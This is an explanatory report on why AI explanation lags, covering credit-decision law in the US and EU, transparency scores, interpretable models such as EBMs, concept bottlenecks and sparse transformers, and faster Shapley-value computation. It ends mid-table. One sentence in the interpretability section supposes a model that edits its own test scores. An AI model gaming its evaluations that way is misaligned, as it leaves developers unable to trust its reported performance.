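| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | Revised 100 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' searches for the other 6 |

Disclosure rose in 2024 largely because companies were asked for information. They could now add new information to their reports, and each did so for 16.6 indicators on average. The gain was real, but it provides little evidence of what companies would have published unprompted.

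The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), all of which scored poorly. A rough calculation from the published group averages suggests that the other nine companies averaged about 49. Excluding the four new companies therefore removes around half of the 18-point fall, and the stricter indicators must account for some of the rest.

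Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and the French company Mistral lost 37, while Amazon lost only 2. Someone would have to score the 2025 disclosures on the old indicators to find out how much less transparent companies as a group have become. No 2026 edition appears to be out yet.

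Differences between companies in the same year are better evidence, because the companies were all scored on the same indicators. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which can ask questions before they sign a contract. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the only scored members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, were all in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have nothing to gain from a very good one. Both patterns fit the incentive argument.

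The index also gives reason to doubt that companies withhold information mainly to protect trade secrets. In 2023 no company scored above 54, yet 82 of the 100 indicators were each satisfied by at least one company. So for most of what a company withheld, some other developer had published the equivalent. This is not conclusive, because a market leader may lose more by revealing its methods than a smaller rival does. But in a later year IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, a gap too large for commercial pressure alone to explain. Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency.

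### Laboratories that do pay for interpretability

Developers gain something from explaining their models, since Anthropic traces circuits in its commercial models and Google DeepMind keeps an interpretability team. Anthropic has also published methods that outsiders can use, at its own expense. Yet it is in the middle group of the transparency index, where the average score is 36, and its own score fell 5 points in 2025. A company can evidently work hard to understand its models while disclosing less about them.

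The incentive argument can account for this if it distinguishes between the people who read explanations. A developer gains directly when its engineers find a fault before release, because customers will not want a model that, for example, edits its own test scores. It gains very little when an applicant refused a loan by another company gets a letter that better explains why. We would therefore expect developers to fund tools for their engineers and neglect explanations for the public. This is consistent with the successes of explanation research, which have mostly been in debugging.

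These laboratories' results suggest that commercial incentives alone don't explain the lag. Google DeepMind's researchers had money, skill and full access to a model's internals, but their sparse autoencoders performed worse than a linear probe. Better incentives would lead to more such research, but they can't guarantee that it succeeds for large language models.

### American reasons for refusal

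American lenders do explain their adverse credit decisions, because the law has required it for about fifty years. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments to that act. Legislators wanted consumers to learn, for example, that the reason was that they had lived in the area only a short time or had recently changed jobs.

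Chung and colleagues point out that the regulation implementing the act requires a lender to give specific, principal reasons for its decision, and that telling an applicant she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. An explanation such as "because 0.40 is less than 0.50" would therefore be unlawful in the United States, and it would also be useless to the applicant.

The official commentary from the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes two acceptable ways for a lender to pick the principal reasons for denying credit (*Comment for 1002.9*). Both suit a scorecard, a simple model that gives points for each fact and adds them up. For example, if the pass mark is 190, an applicant who gets 150 fails.

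| | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 70 | 82 | 60 |
| Debts | 35 | 60 | 55 |
| Time in job | 45 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 192 | 175 |

Under the first method, the lender compares her with people who only just passed. She falls short by 25 points on debts, 12 on income and 5 on time in the job. Under the second, the lender compares her with all applicants. She falls short by 20 points on debts and 15 on time in the job, and is 10 points ahead on income. A letter that gives two reasons would therefore list debts and income under the first method, and debts and time in the job under the second. The CFPB accepts either method, along with any other that gives substantially similar results.

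Both letters are true on a scorecard, and anyone with the table can check them. A neural network has no separate points for each fact, so the lender needs an attribution method to produce substitutes. SHAP is an obvious candidate because it exactly reproduces the second method's numbers on this scorecard when all applicants are the comparison. On a network, SHAP's values also depend on how the software fills in hidden facts, and the lender has no points to compare them with when judging whether the results are "substantially similar".

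### Why a lawful letter can still mislead

Under the American commentary, the reasons a lender gives do have to be accurate. They must describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not omit a principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness. A lender breaks this rule if its letter cites debts when the applicant's postcode was the deciding factor.

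But a letter can comply with the rule and reveal very little about the model. Under the commentary, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", although "short residence" was one of the legislators' examples in 1976. If the lender's model marked the applicant down for having too *few* debts, because it had learned to treat the lack of a repayment record as a risk, a letter that gave "existing debts" as the reason would name the right factor but lead her to think she had too many.

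Breaches are also hard to detect. A lender that relies on an unfaithful attribution may believe what its letter says. The applicant has no access to the model, and a regulator who reads the letter will find nothing odd about it. The regulator would have to rerun the model to discover the postcode effect.

A CFPB circular (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) dealt with lenders who use AI and tick reasons on the bureau's sample form that don't match the real ones. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed on its *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

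The duty remains, because the circulars only interpreted it. The regulation, its commentary and the instructions for the sample forms are also still in place. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, carried these in August 2026, and under them it is still not enough for lenders to tick the closest listed reason. But the withdrawal removed a clear public statement that complexity is no excuse. Lenders may also conclude that the bureau is now less interested in enforcing the rule, though the withdrawal doesn't prove that.

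### The Austrian phone contract

European law goes further on paper. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, by failing to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this finding was unsure what the firm should hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

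The CJEU answered this question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, and its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the ruling. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, so a printout of all the network's weights would not meet the requirement. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell customers how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

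The court's suggestion fits the refused loan well, because the engineer's reruns tested such changes. The lender could write to the applicant that paying off half her debts would not have got her the loan but living elsewhere would have, and nobody would need to understand the network to write that letter.

The lender would still choose which changes to report. It could truthfully write that a much higher income would have secured the loan, without mentioning the postcode. That omission would be hard to reconcile with the lender's duty to explain which data it used and how, but the applicant would have no way to notice it.

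The ruling also weakens the trade-secret defence. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Member states may not have a rule that trade secrets always take precedence. An applicant can therefore get an answer about a lender's model without competitors seeing the model.

The GDPR has applied since 2018, but even before then scholars disagreed about whether it gave people a right to an explanation of individual decisions or only to general information about how a system works. Chung and colleagues still treated the question as open in 2024. For almost seven years, a company could choose the narrower reading to save money, while a more cautious one could assume it had to explain individual decisions. Few customers will challenge a company's reading in court when only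 €10 a month is at stake.

### The AI Act and its postponement

The European Union's AI Act adds two duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the businesses that use them, such as lenders, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 86 lets a person affected by a lending decision ask the lender for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, unless other EU law already gives them that right.

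Chung and colleagues object that Article 13 sets no measurable threshold for transparency and that the Act does not address explainability. The first objection still holds, but the second is out of date because they quoted the 2021 draft, which had no equivalent of Article 86. Article 86 is also vague. The lender could explain that a loan officer had considered the model's score together with the file, and that debts were the main element of the decision. This would describe the model's role but not how it arrived at 0.40.

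Lenders were due to start complying with the high-risk requirements on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed those requirements, including Article 13. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include credit assessment according to the National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

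The amendments don't change Article 86, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the starting date for every provision without its own date. But the right in Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. If the refused applicant invoked Article 86 today, the lender could argue that its model is not yet legally a high-risk system.

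An exemption for existing systems may matter more than the delay. If a system is on the market or in use before the new date, the Act will apply to it only once its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender that puts its network into service in November 2027 could keep using it for years without meeting either duty, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Lenders retrain their models on new loans, so how long they stay exempt may depend on whether retraining counts as such a change.

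### Weak law or missing methods?

Some evidence supports the view that weak law is to blame. The main European duties have never applied, the GDPR's meaning was unsettled for years, and the American commentary requires only the name of a factor. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where companies are most opaque. They also found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than the rest. But the difference came mostly from information about how customers may use the models, which is easy to publish. And because the code is voluntary, the companies that signed it may already have been more open.

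The opposing view is that the law can't require explanations that existing methods can't produce. Chung and colleagues fear that it will try anyway, and that governance will become a "box-ticking" exercise. This worry is serious because if a law requires an explanation and nobody can check whether it is faithful, the cheapest way to comply is to buy software that writes plausible letters. A stricter duty would then produce more letters without improving understanding. Chung and colleagues already see companies marketing half-finished explanation products in response to the new laws.

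The European postponement is weak evidence for this view. The amending regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards, but those standards cover much more than explanation, including accuracy, security and risk management. The regulation also cites delays in setting up national authorities, an administrative failure unrelated to the limits of science.

For a large language model that writes a memo, the second view is mostly right. Legislatures could not have created a method for reading such a model's reasons by requiring one. A law that tried to in 2020 would have either effectively banned these models or led many companies to pretend they had such a method. A law could still bar these models from lending decisions.

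A lack of methods is a much less convincing explanation for the lender's original scoring network. Lenders could always have rerun the model on altered files, which takes little computing for a model with a few inputs. They could also have used scorecards. Chung and colleagues read the American act as already ruling out any black box whose main factors the lender can't isolate, and a regulator who took that reading seriously could have asked lenders to prove that their stated reasons were right. In credit, vague duties and a lack of checking probably explain more of the gap than missing methods. This is a judgement about what was feasible, because nobody has compared similar lenders under strict and lax rules.

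Laws can also change companies' incentives without prescribing a method. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, as Chung and colleagues describe it, would have done this in cases where a high-risk system harmed someone. Normally the injured person must prove that a fault in the system caused the harm, which is very hard with a black box. Under the proposal, courts would have presumed the link unless the company showed that the claimant had access to enough evidence and expertise to prove it. This would have given companies a reason to make their systems explainable, because a company that could explain its system could have put the burden of proof back on the claimant. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025.

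## What do recent software approaches offer?

Some researchers now build models that people can read instead of trying to explain black boxes, first for tabular data and more recently for images and text. Others write shared software that makes existing explanation methods easier to use. A readable model's explanation is its own calculation, so no separate answer key is needed to check the explanation, at least for the part people can read. Shared software reduces the skill and labour needed to apply explanation methods, but it doesn't correct flaws in the methods themselves.

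### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019) that training a black box and explaining it afterwards is the wrong way to make decisions that can ruin someone's life. Her main example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again.

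Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS scores with a simple formula that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the formula could fit the scores well even if COMPAS never used race. The scores could still disadvantage one group more than another, but her point is about what COMPAS computes. An explanation can therefore match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them.

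She also thinks black boxes are hard to combine with what a judge already knows. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current charge is, and many judges may not realise that they have to do so themselves. COMPAS also uses more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

Her alternative for the same task fits in four lines:

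1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

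With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases, or 100 loans for a lender with 10,000 past loans. Finding the best list of rules is computationally very hard in general, but CORELS took less than a minute on this data from one county in Florida. The rules and COMPAS had similar false positive and false negative rates on that county's data.

This comparison is limited evidence against models that are too complicated to read. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read it if its owner published it. The result mainly shows that courts gain no accuracy from the secrecy. For the wider claim that readable models can match complicated ones, she relies on other work, including her own project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. In that project, different algorithms performed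 within 1% of each other on a fixed version of the data. Readable models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than any choice of algorithm did.

### Reading the refusal from a set of curves

A four-line rule list would probably be too crude for a lender. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is more flexible but still readable. It has one curve for each fact about the applicant, plus a few two-way curves for pairs of facts, and it adds up their values:

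ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = β₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the predicted probability of repayment, β₀ is a starting value, *f*ᵢ is the curve for fact *i*, and *f*ᵢⱼ is the joint effect of facts *i* and *j*. The training software builds the curves through many tiny corrections, one fact at a time, and then adds the pairs that most improve the fit. Unlike the weights in logistic regression, a curve can rise, level off and fall again.

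Suppose the lender trains an EBM on its old loan records, and the EBM picks up the same postcode pattern as the neural network. The refused applicant's score might break down like this:

| Term | Value for her |
| --- | --- |
| Starting value | +0.20 |
| Income | +0.15 |
| Debts | −0.10 |
| Time in job | −0.05 |
| Postcode | −0.56 |
| Income and debts together | −0.05 |
| Total | −0.41 |

A total of −0.41 converts to a probability of 0.40, and she needs a total of at least 0 to reach 0.50. The loan officer can see at once that the postcode caused the refusal, since without it the total would be +0.15 and the probability 0.54. To find out what halving her debts would do, the officer looks up the halved amount on the debts curve. If the value there is −0.05 and the joint term shrinks to −0.03, the total becomes −0.34 and the probability 0.42, which is still a refusal. This check would have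 shown that the letter about debts was wrong.

These answers are exact, and nobody has to decide how to remove a fact from the model's input. Ranking the reasons still requires a comparison, as it does on a scorecard, because a curve's value doesn't show how other applicants did. A model with 200 curves would also be too long to read in practice. And if postcode and bank branch carry the same information, the EBM may split the effect between their curves, so neither looks alarming.

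Rich Caruana and colleagues used a model from this family to show the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data. A doctor could find the pattern in the model without first suspecting it, which is an advantage over rerunning a black box with altered files.

### What readability costs on tabular data

Many researchers assume that interpretable models are less accurate. *XAIR* (2023), a review of 227 articles, says this is usually true, because black boxes can capture complex relationships that interpretable models can't. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She reprints a chart from DARPA's call for proposals on explainable AI that shows accuracy falling smoothly as interpretability rises, and points out that the chart isn't based on data and has no units on its axes.

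Her argument is stronger for tables of meaningful facts. The reason *XAIR* gives applies much more to a linear model than to an EBM, whose curves can capture most of what a neural network would find in a dozen facts about a borrower. But her evidence comes largely from problems she and her collaborators worked on, and skilled enthusiasts may get better results from readable models than an ordinary bank would.

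A difference of 1% may also matter more to a lender than to a researcher, because even a small fall in defaults can save a lot of money. The lender can train both kinds of model on its own records to see how much accuracy it would lose by choosing the readable one.

Rudin would make such comparisons compulsory. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She thinks only policy can overcome the commercial obstacle, since nobody can charge much for a four-line model that anyone can copy. Better software does not remove this cause of the lag.

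### Concept bottlenecks

An EBM needs inputs that mean something separately, and a pixel in a photograph of a mole doesn't. A concept bottleneck model gets round this by first scoring the picture for named concepts and then basing its decision only on those scores:

picture → concept scores → diagnosis

The second step is usually a weighted sum, so a doctor can read it much like a scorecard. MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* gives the example of a bird classifier that might identify "yellow legs" and "blue wings" before predicting a barn swallow.

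A concept score can carry more information than its label admits, a problem known as leakage. Suppose two species have equally yellow legs, but the network gives one a "yellow legs" score of 0.91 and the other 0.93. The second step can then tell them apart by the second decimal place, and the explanation will give yellow legs as the reason. Adding concepts makes leakage easier. If the network summarises each picture in three numbers, and three concept scores are different weighted sums of those numbers, the second step can solve three equations and recover the whole summary, whatever the concepts are called. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) recounts that earlier researchers replaced the concepts with random words and got similar accuracy.

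De Santis and colleagues did this work at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, and MIT publicised it in March 2026. They thought that concepts people choose in advance might be useless for the task or impossible to learn from the pictures. (Language models had suggested "warm to the touch" for photographs of skin.) They therefore took the concepts from a finished black box:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the black box's activations.
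2. GPT-4.1 looked at ten pictures that activated each feature and ten that didn't, and gave the feature a name.
3. GPT-4.1 then marked the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 pictures.
4. The researchers trained a new layer to predict these marks, and a final weighted sum to turn the concepts into a decision.

They regarded each name as only a hypothesis about its feature, so they kept the third step instead of using the autoencoder's features directly. To limit leakage, they adjusted the final step until an average of five concepts accounted for at least 95% of the total contribution to each class's score.

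| Pictures | Black box | De Santis and colleagues | Best rival bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Seven kinds of skin lesion | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 general categories | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The new method clearly outperformed the other bottlenecks, but the black box outperformed it every time, by the widest margin on skin lesions, where mistakes matter most. So the trade-off that is hard to find in loan records does exist for images, at least with current methods.

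In one misdiagnosed lesion, the model had wrongly scored "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" as present. Setting that score to zero produced the right diagnosis. A dermatologist can check this explanation quickly by looking for such nests in the photograph, as participants could quickly check explanations in the maze experiments.

De Santis and colleagues don't claim to have eliminated leakage. On the bird pictures, real concepts did no better than random words once the model could use about ten per prediction. They also concede that only the final step is readable. The network that decides whether a picture contains "nests" is still a black box and may be responding to something else.

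### Language models with most of their connections removed

Language is even harder, because nobody can list in advance the concepts a general-purpose model will need. In November 2025, OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to discourage superposition during training instead of untangling it afterwards. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has so few connections that it can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

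The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it with everything else fixed at its average activity. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the equivalent parts of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only these parts badly damaged performance on the tasks.

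The part that closes quotations uses only nine connections, so it can be described in full. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention step then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

A second example provides better evidence that the explanations are right, because the explanation correctly predicted a new mistake, which is a much harder test than sounding sensible. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a model averaged an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. This average shrinks as the number of tokens grows, so two open brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long enough nested list should make the model close only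 one bracket, and it did. Long nested lists also caused this mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, presents evidence that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, for both training and use, and the researchers could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to build or fully explain a leading model this way. They hope instead to study sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, or to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early trial, they changed a sparse model's signal for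 which type of quotation mark to write, carried the change across a bridge, and made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other type.

### A language model with named concepts

A company called Guide Labs chose a cheaper constraint. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept layer just before the output. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain, this layer rewrites the model's last activation as a sum of three parts. The score for any next token is then

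score = *k*·*w* + *u*·*w* + ε·*w*

where *w* holds the output weights for that token, *k* combines the directions of 33,732 named concepts, *u* combines a much larger number of unnamed ones, and ε is whatever remains. Each named concept has its own share. If "personal debt" is active at strength 0.8, and its direction multiplied by the weights for "refuse" gives 1.5, the concept adds exactly 1.2 to the score for "refuse".

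The model learned these concepts from about 11 billion passages of training text labelled by another AI model. To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues replaced the model's concept scores with the labels for part of the training, so that later calculations couldn't depend on information hidden in the scores. They also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts, and randomly dropped the unnamed part so that the model wouldn't rely on it.

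The company says the trade-off for readability is fairly small. The concept layer takes up 4% of the parameters, and in the company's own comparison, the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. The company also reports that its four measures of interpretability improve as models grow. However, training directly rewards what three of these measures track, and the fourth relies on an AI judge to rate whether a concept's top words match its name.

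The equation is exact, but it covers only the end of the network. Suppose the lender's memo came from such a model, and the applicant's postcode led the earlier layers to activate "personal debt" more strongly. The breakdown would correctly show that "personal debt" raised the score for "refuse", but it would not show the postcode. The postcode could also affect the score through an unnamed concept. Steerling-8B can retrieve training passages that resemble its output, which might give the lender a clue, but Madsen and colleagues say that this resemblance isn't a causal account of where the output came from.

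An outside test raises doubts about whether adjusting the named concepts can correct mistakes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B 400 medical cases. It flagged only 51 of the 144 dangerous ones. They then adjusted the 20 concepts most associated with each type of danger. On the doctor-written cases, their best setting corrected 17 of 85 missed dangers but undid 25 of 47 correct warnings. Adjusting random concepts corrected 26 and undid 29, a difference that could be due to chance.

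This is a poor result for a model whose selling point is control, although the test was hard to pass. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* notes that Steerling-8B is a base model, not trained to follow instructions. Basu and colleagues also describe its concepts as medical, whereas Madsen and colleagues classify only 8% of them under medicine. In June 2026 Guide Labs began offering, by invitation, a version that follows instructions, as announced in *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026). Repeating the medical test on that version would be much more informative.

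### Shared tools

A lender that keeps using a black-box model can get free software to help explain it. SHAP, Captum and InterpretML are widely used libraries for attributing a model's outputs to its inputs and for building interpretable models. For language models, researchers share pretrained autoencoders, websites for exploring features, and code for changing activations.

| Tool | What the user does | What access it needs |
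| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | Supplies an applicant and a comparison group, and gets each fact's share of the score | The model's outputs; some faster versions also read its internals |
| Captum | Chooses an attribution method and a baseline for a network built in PyTorch, a common programming framework | The network itself, including its gradients for many methods |
| InterpretML | Trains an EBM and inspects its curves | The training data |
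| Gemma Scope 2 | Downloads sparse autoencoders and transcoders that Google DeepMind has already trained | The weights of Google's open Gemma 3 models |
| Neuronpedia | Types a sentence into a website and sees which features respond | A web browser, for the models it covers |
| NNsight | Writes code that reads or changes activations while a model runs | Open weights, on the user's own machine or a remote server |

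With SHAP, an engineer can produce the refused applicant's chart in a few lines of code. That ease has a drawback, because the engineer can also accept the default settings without noticing that they decide the answer. Captum's integrated gradients, for instance, uses a baseline of zero unless the user sets another. On raw loan data, the applicant would be compared with somebody who has no income, no debts and no time in a job. (If the lender has rescaled its data so that zero means average, the default is reasonable.)

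A researcher investigating the memo could use Neuronpedia to find a feature that responds to debt, then use NNsight to suppress it and see whether the recommendation changes. These steps used to require a lot of custom programming, but they work only on open models. A lender that rents a closed commercial model over the internet can do little more than vary the file and compare the memos.

In the medical study, Basu and colleagues also tested a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They found no ready-made autoencoder for it, so they trained one on text from their 400 cases. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, far too many to read as a short list of concepts. Adjusting the 20 features most associated with danger changed none of the model's decisions. These results may reflect a weakness of autoencoders in general, but it is just as likely that this one was poor because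 it was trained on so little text.

### Handing the work to AI

Labour is the other bottleneck that software might remove. Gao and colleagues took roughly a day of a researcher's time to interpret each circuit by hand, and these circuits perform some of the simplest tasks a small model does.

Naming concepts with AI is already cheap. De Santis and colleagues spent about $0.02 per concept on naming with GPT-4.1 and $0.14 on labeling pictures, so the 2,648 concepts for their largest dataset cost around $420. The names can also be good. In a blind test by Madsen and colleagues, people rated how well names fitted the words associated with a concept. AI-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and human ones 3.50, though the test covered only 34 concepts. But in the skin-lesion study, GPT-4.1 produced doubtful concepts about skin tone, apparently because it treated traces of the highlighting in its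 example pictures as meaningful.

AI agents that carry out whole investigations have had mixed results in 2026. The automated investigators in *AuditBench* and *Pando* got only limited help from interpretability tools, so faster investigators evidently don't make up for weak tools. Gao and colleagues suspect that a lack of simple enough parts for describing a model's computations holds automation back, and they hope sparse circuits will supply those parts.

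Automation could also produce wrong explanations faster than people can check them. The bracket experiment suggests that an agent would be more useful for testing explanations than for writing labels. The agent could use each proposed explanation to predict an input on which the model will fail, then run the model on that input. A failed prediction would be enough to reject a false explanation, so researchers would not need to know the true one beforehand.

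## What can hardware contribute?

Checking explanations by experiment requires many runs of the model, as do several explanation methods. Faster chips can shorten this work. Some chips can also provide evidence of which model produced an answer, and a few small chips run models simple enough for people to read.

### Exact Shapley values on a faster chip

Computing exact SHAP values requires the average score for every combination of the applicant's facts. *n* facts have 2ⁿ combinations, so each additional fact doubles the work. If the model takes one millisecond per combination, the calculation takes 2ⁿ milliseconds.

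| Facts | Combinations | Time | Time on a chip 100 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second | 0.01 seconds |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 17.5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 12.4 days | 3 hours |
| 40 | 1.10 trillion | 35 years | 127 days |

The faster chip helps a lot with 30 facts. But each added fact doubles the number of combinations, so a 100-fold speed-up would let a lender already willing to wait 12.4 days go from 30 facts to only 36. One millisecond per combination is also optimistic. The software hides a fact by averaging over other applicants, so with 100 of them each combination takes 100 runs, which cancels the speed-up.

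Engineers therefore usually sample some of the combinations. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) describes KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for doing this, which finds the shares φᵢ that minimise

Σ weight(*S*) × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(∅) − Σ φᵢ]²

where the outer sum runs over the sampled combinations *S*, the inner one over the facts in *S*, and all the shares must add up to the applicant's score minus the average. For the refused applicant's income and debts, the closest fit is +0.15 and −0.25, the same as the exact SHAP values.

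With many facts, the answer depends on which combinations the software happens to draw. The random error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a chip 100 times as fast makes it ten times smaller. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) compared sampled values with exact ones for a type of model that allows both, and found that the number of samples needed rose sharply with the number of features. (The paper proposes an exact method, so it had an interest in showing the weakness of sampling.)

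### Using the structure of the model

For some models, software can compute exact Shapley values without going through every combination of facts about an applicant. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions until they reach a leaf, which holds a number. Lenders often use ensembles that add up the numbers from hundreds of trees. Shapley values also add up, so the software can handle one leaf at a time, considering only the few facts on the path to that leaf.

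Suppose a leaf holds 0.8. To reach it, an applicant needs a high income, which 60% of past applicants had, and low debts, which half of those had. If the software's input includes neither fact about a new applicant, the leaf contributes 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24. Adding that her income is high divides this by 0.6, which gives 0.40. Adding that her debts are high makes the contribution zero. Averaging the changes over the two orders in which these facts can be added gives +0.08 for income and −0.32 for debts.

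Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, calculate the same values as

φᵢ = *R*(*q*ᵢ − 1) ∫₀¹ Π (1 − *p* + *pq*ⱼ) d*p*

Here *R* is 0.24, *q*ᵢ is the factor by which learning fact *i* multiplies *R* (1/0.6 for income and 0 for debts), and the product covers the other facts on the path. The software has each of those other facts with probability *p*. For income, this gives 0.24 × 0.667 × ½ = 0.08. The program evaluates the product at eight fixed values of *p* and takes a weighted average instead of solving the integral for every leaf. The result is as accurate as the computer's ordinary arithmetic allows.

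Much of the gain in these methods' speed came from better mathematics. Mitchell, Frank and Holmes (2020), in *GPUTreeShap*, moved an earlier tree algorithm to a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. One GPU was up to 19 times as fast as two 20-core conventional processors. In 2026 Wettenstein and colleagues timed that program against their own on models with up to 784 features. For 1,000 pictures of clothing and an ensemble of 10,000 trees, the older method took 51.8 seconds on a conventional processor and 14.1 on a GPU. The new one took 5.6 seconds on the conventional processor and 2.4 on the GPU. On 10 of the 11 models with both times available, the new method without a GPU was faster than the old method with one. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports an average gain of about 5.5 times over the Wettenstein method on the same GPU, again from a better algorithm.

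The fast method fills in hidden facts from the shares of past applicants stored in the tree, so the lender can't use it to compare the applicant with approved borrowers only. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that it can explain two trees differently even if they give every applicant the same score. A version with an explicit comparison group avoids this but can be much slower. None of these methods applies directly to a neural network. Some engineers train a tree ensemble to imitate the network and explain the imitation, but that explanation may not be faithful to the network.

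### Explanations on Google's chips

In *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Machine Learning using Tensor Processing Units*, Pan and Mishra (2021) also tried to speed up explanations of neural networks, using Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip built to multiply grids of numbers. The chip's core is a square of 65,536 small calculators that pass numbers to their neighbours.

To suit the chip, they approximated a whole network by a single convolution, an operation that slides one small grid of weights *K* across the input. If *X* is the input and *Y* the network's output, a Fourier transform *F* turns the search for *K* into a division:

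*K* = *F*⁻¹(*F*(*Y*) / *F*(*X*))

The program then blanks out one part of the input at a time and records how much the approximation's output changes. Pan and Mishra (2023), in *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, added Shapley values and integrated gradients. They timed the explanation of ten cases using two networks, VGG19 for small photographs and ResNet50 for detecting malware.

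| Method and network | Conventional processor | One GPU | 128 TPU cores | TPU speed relative to GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
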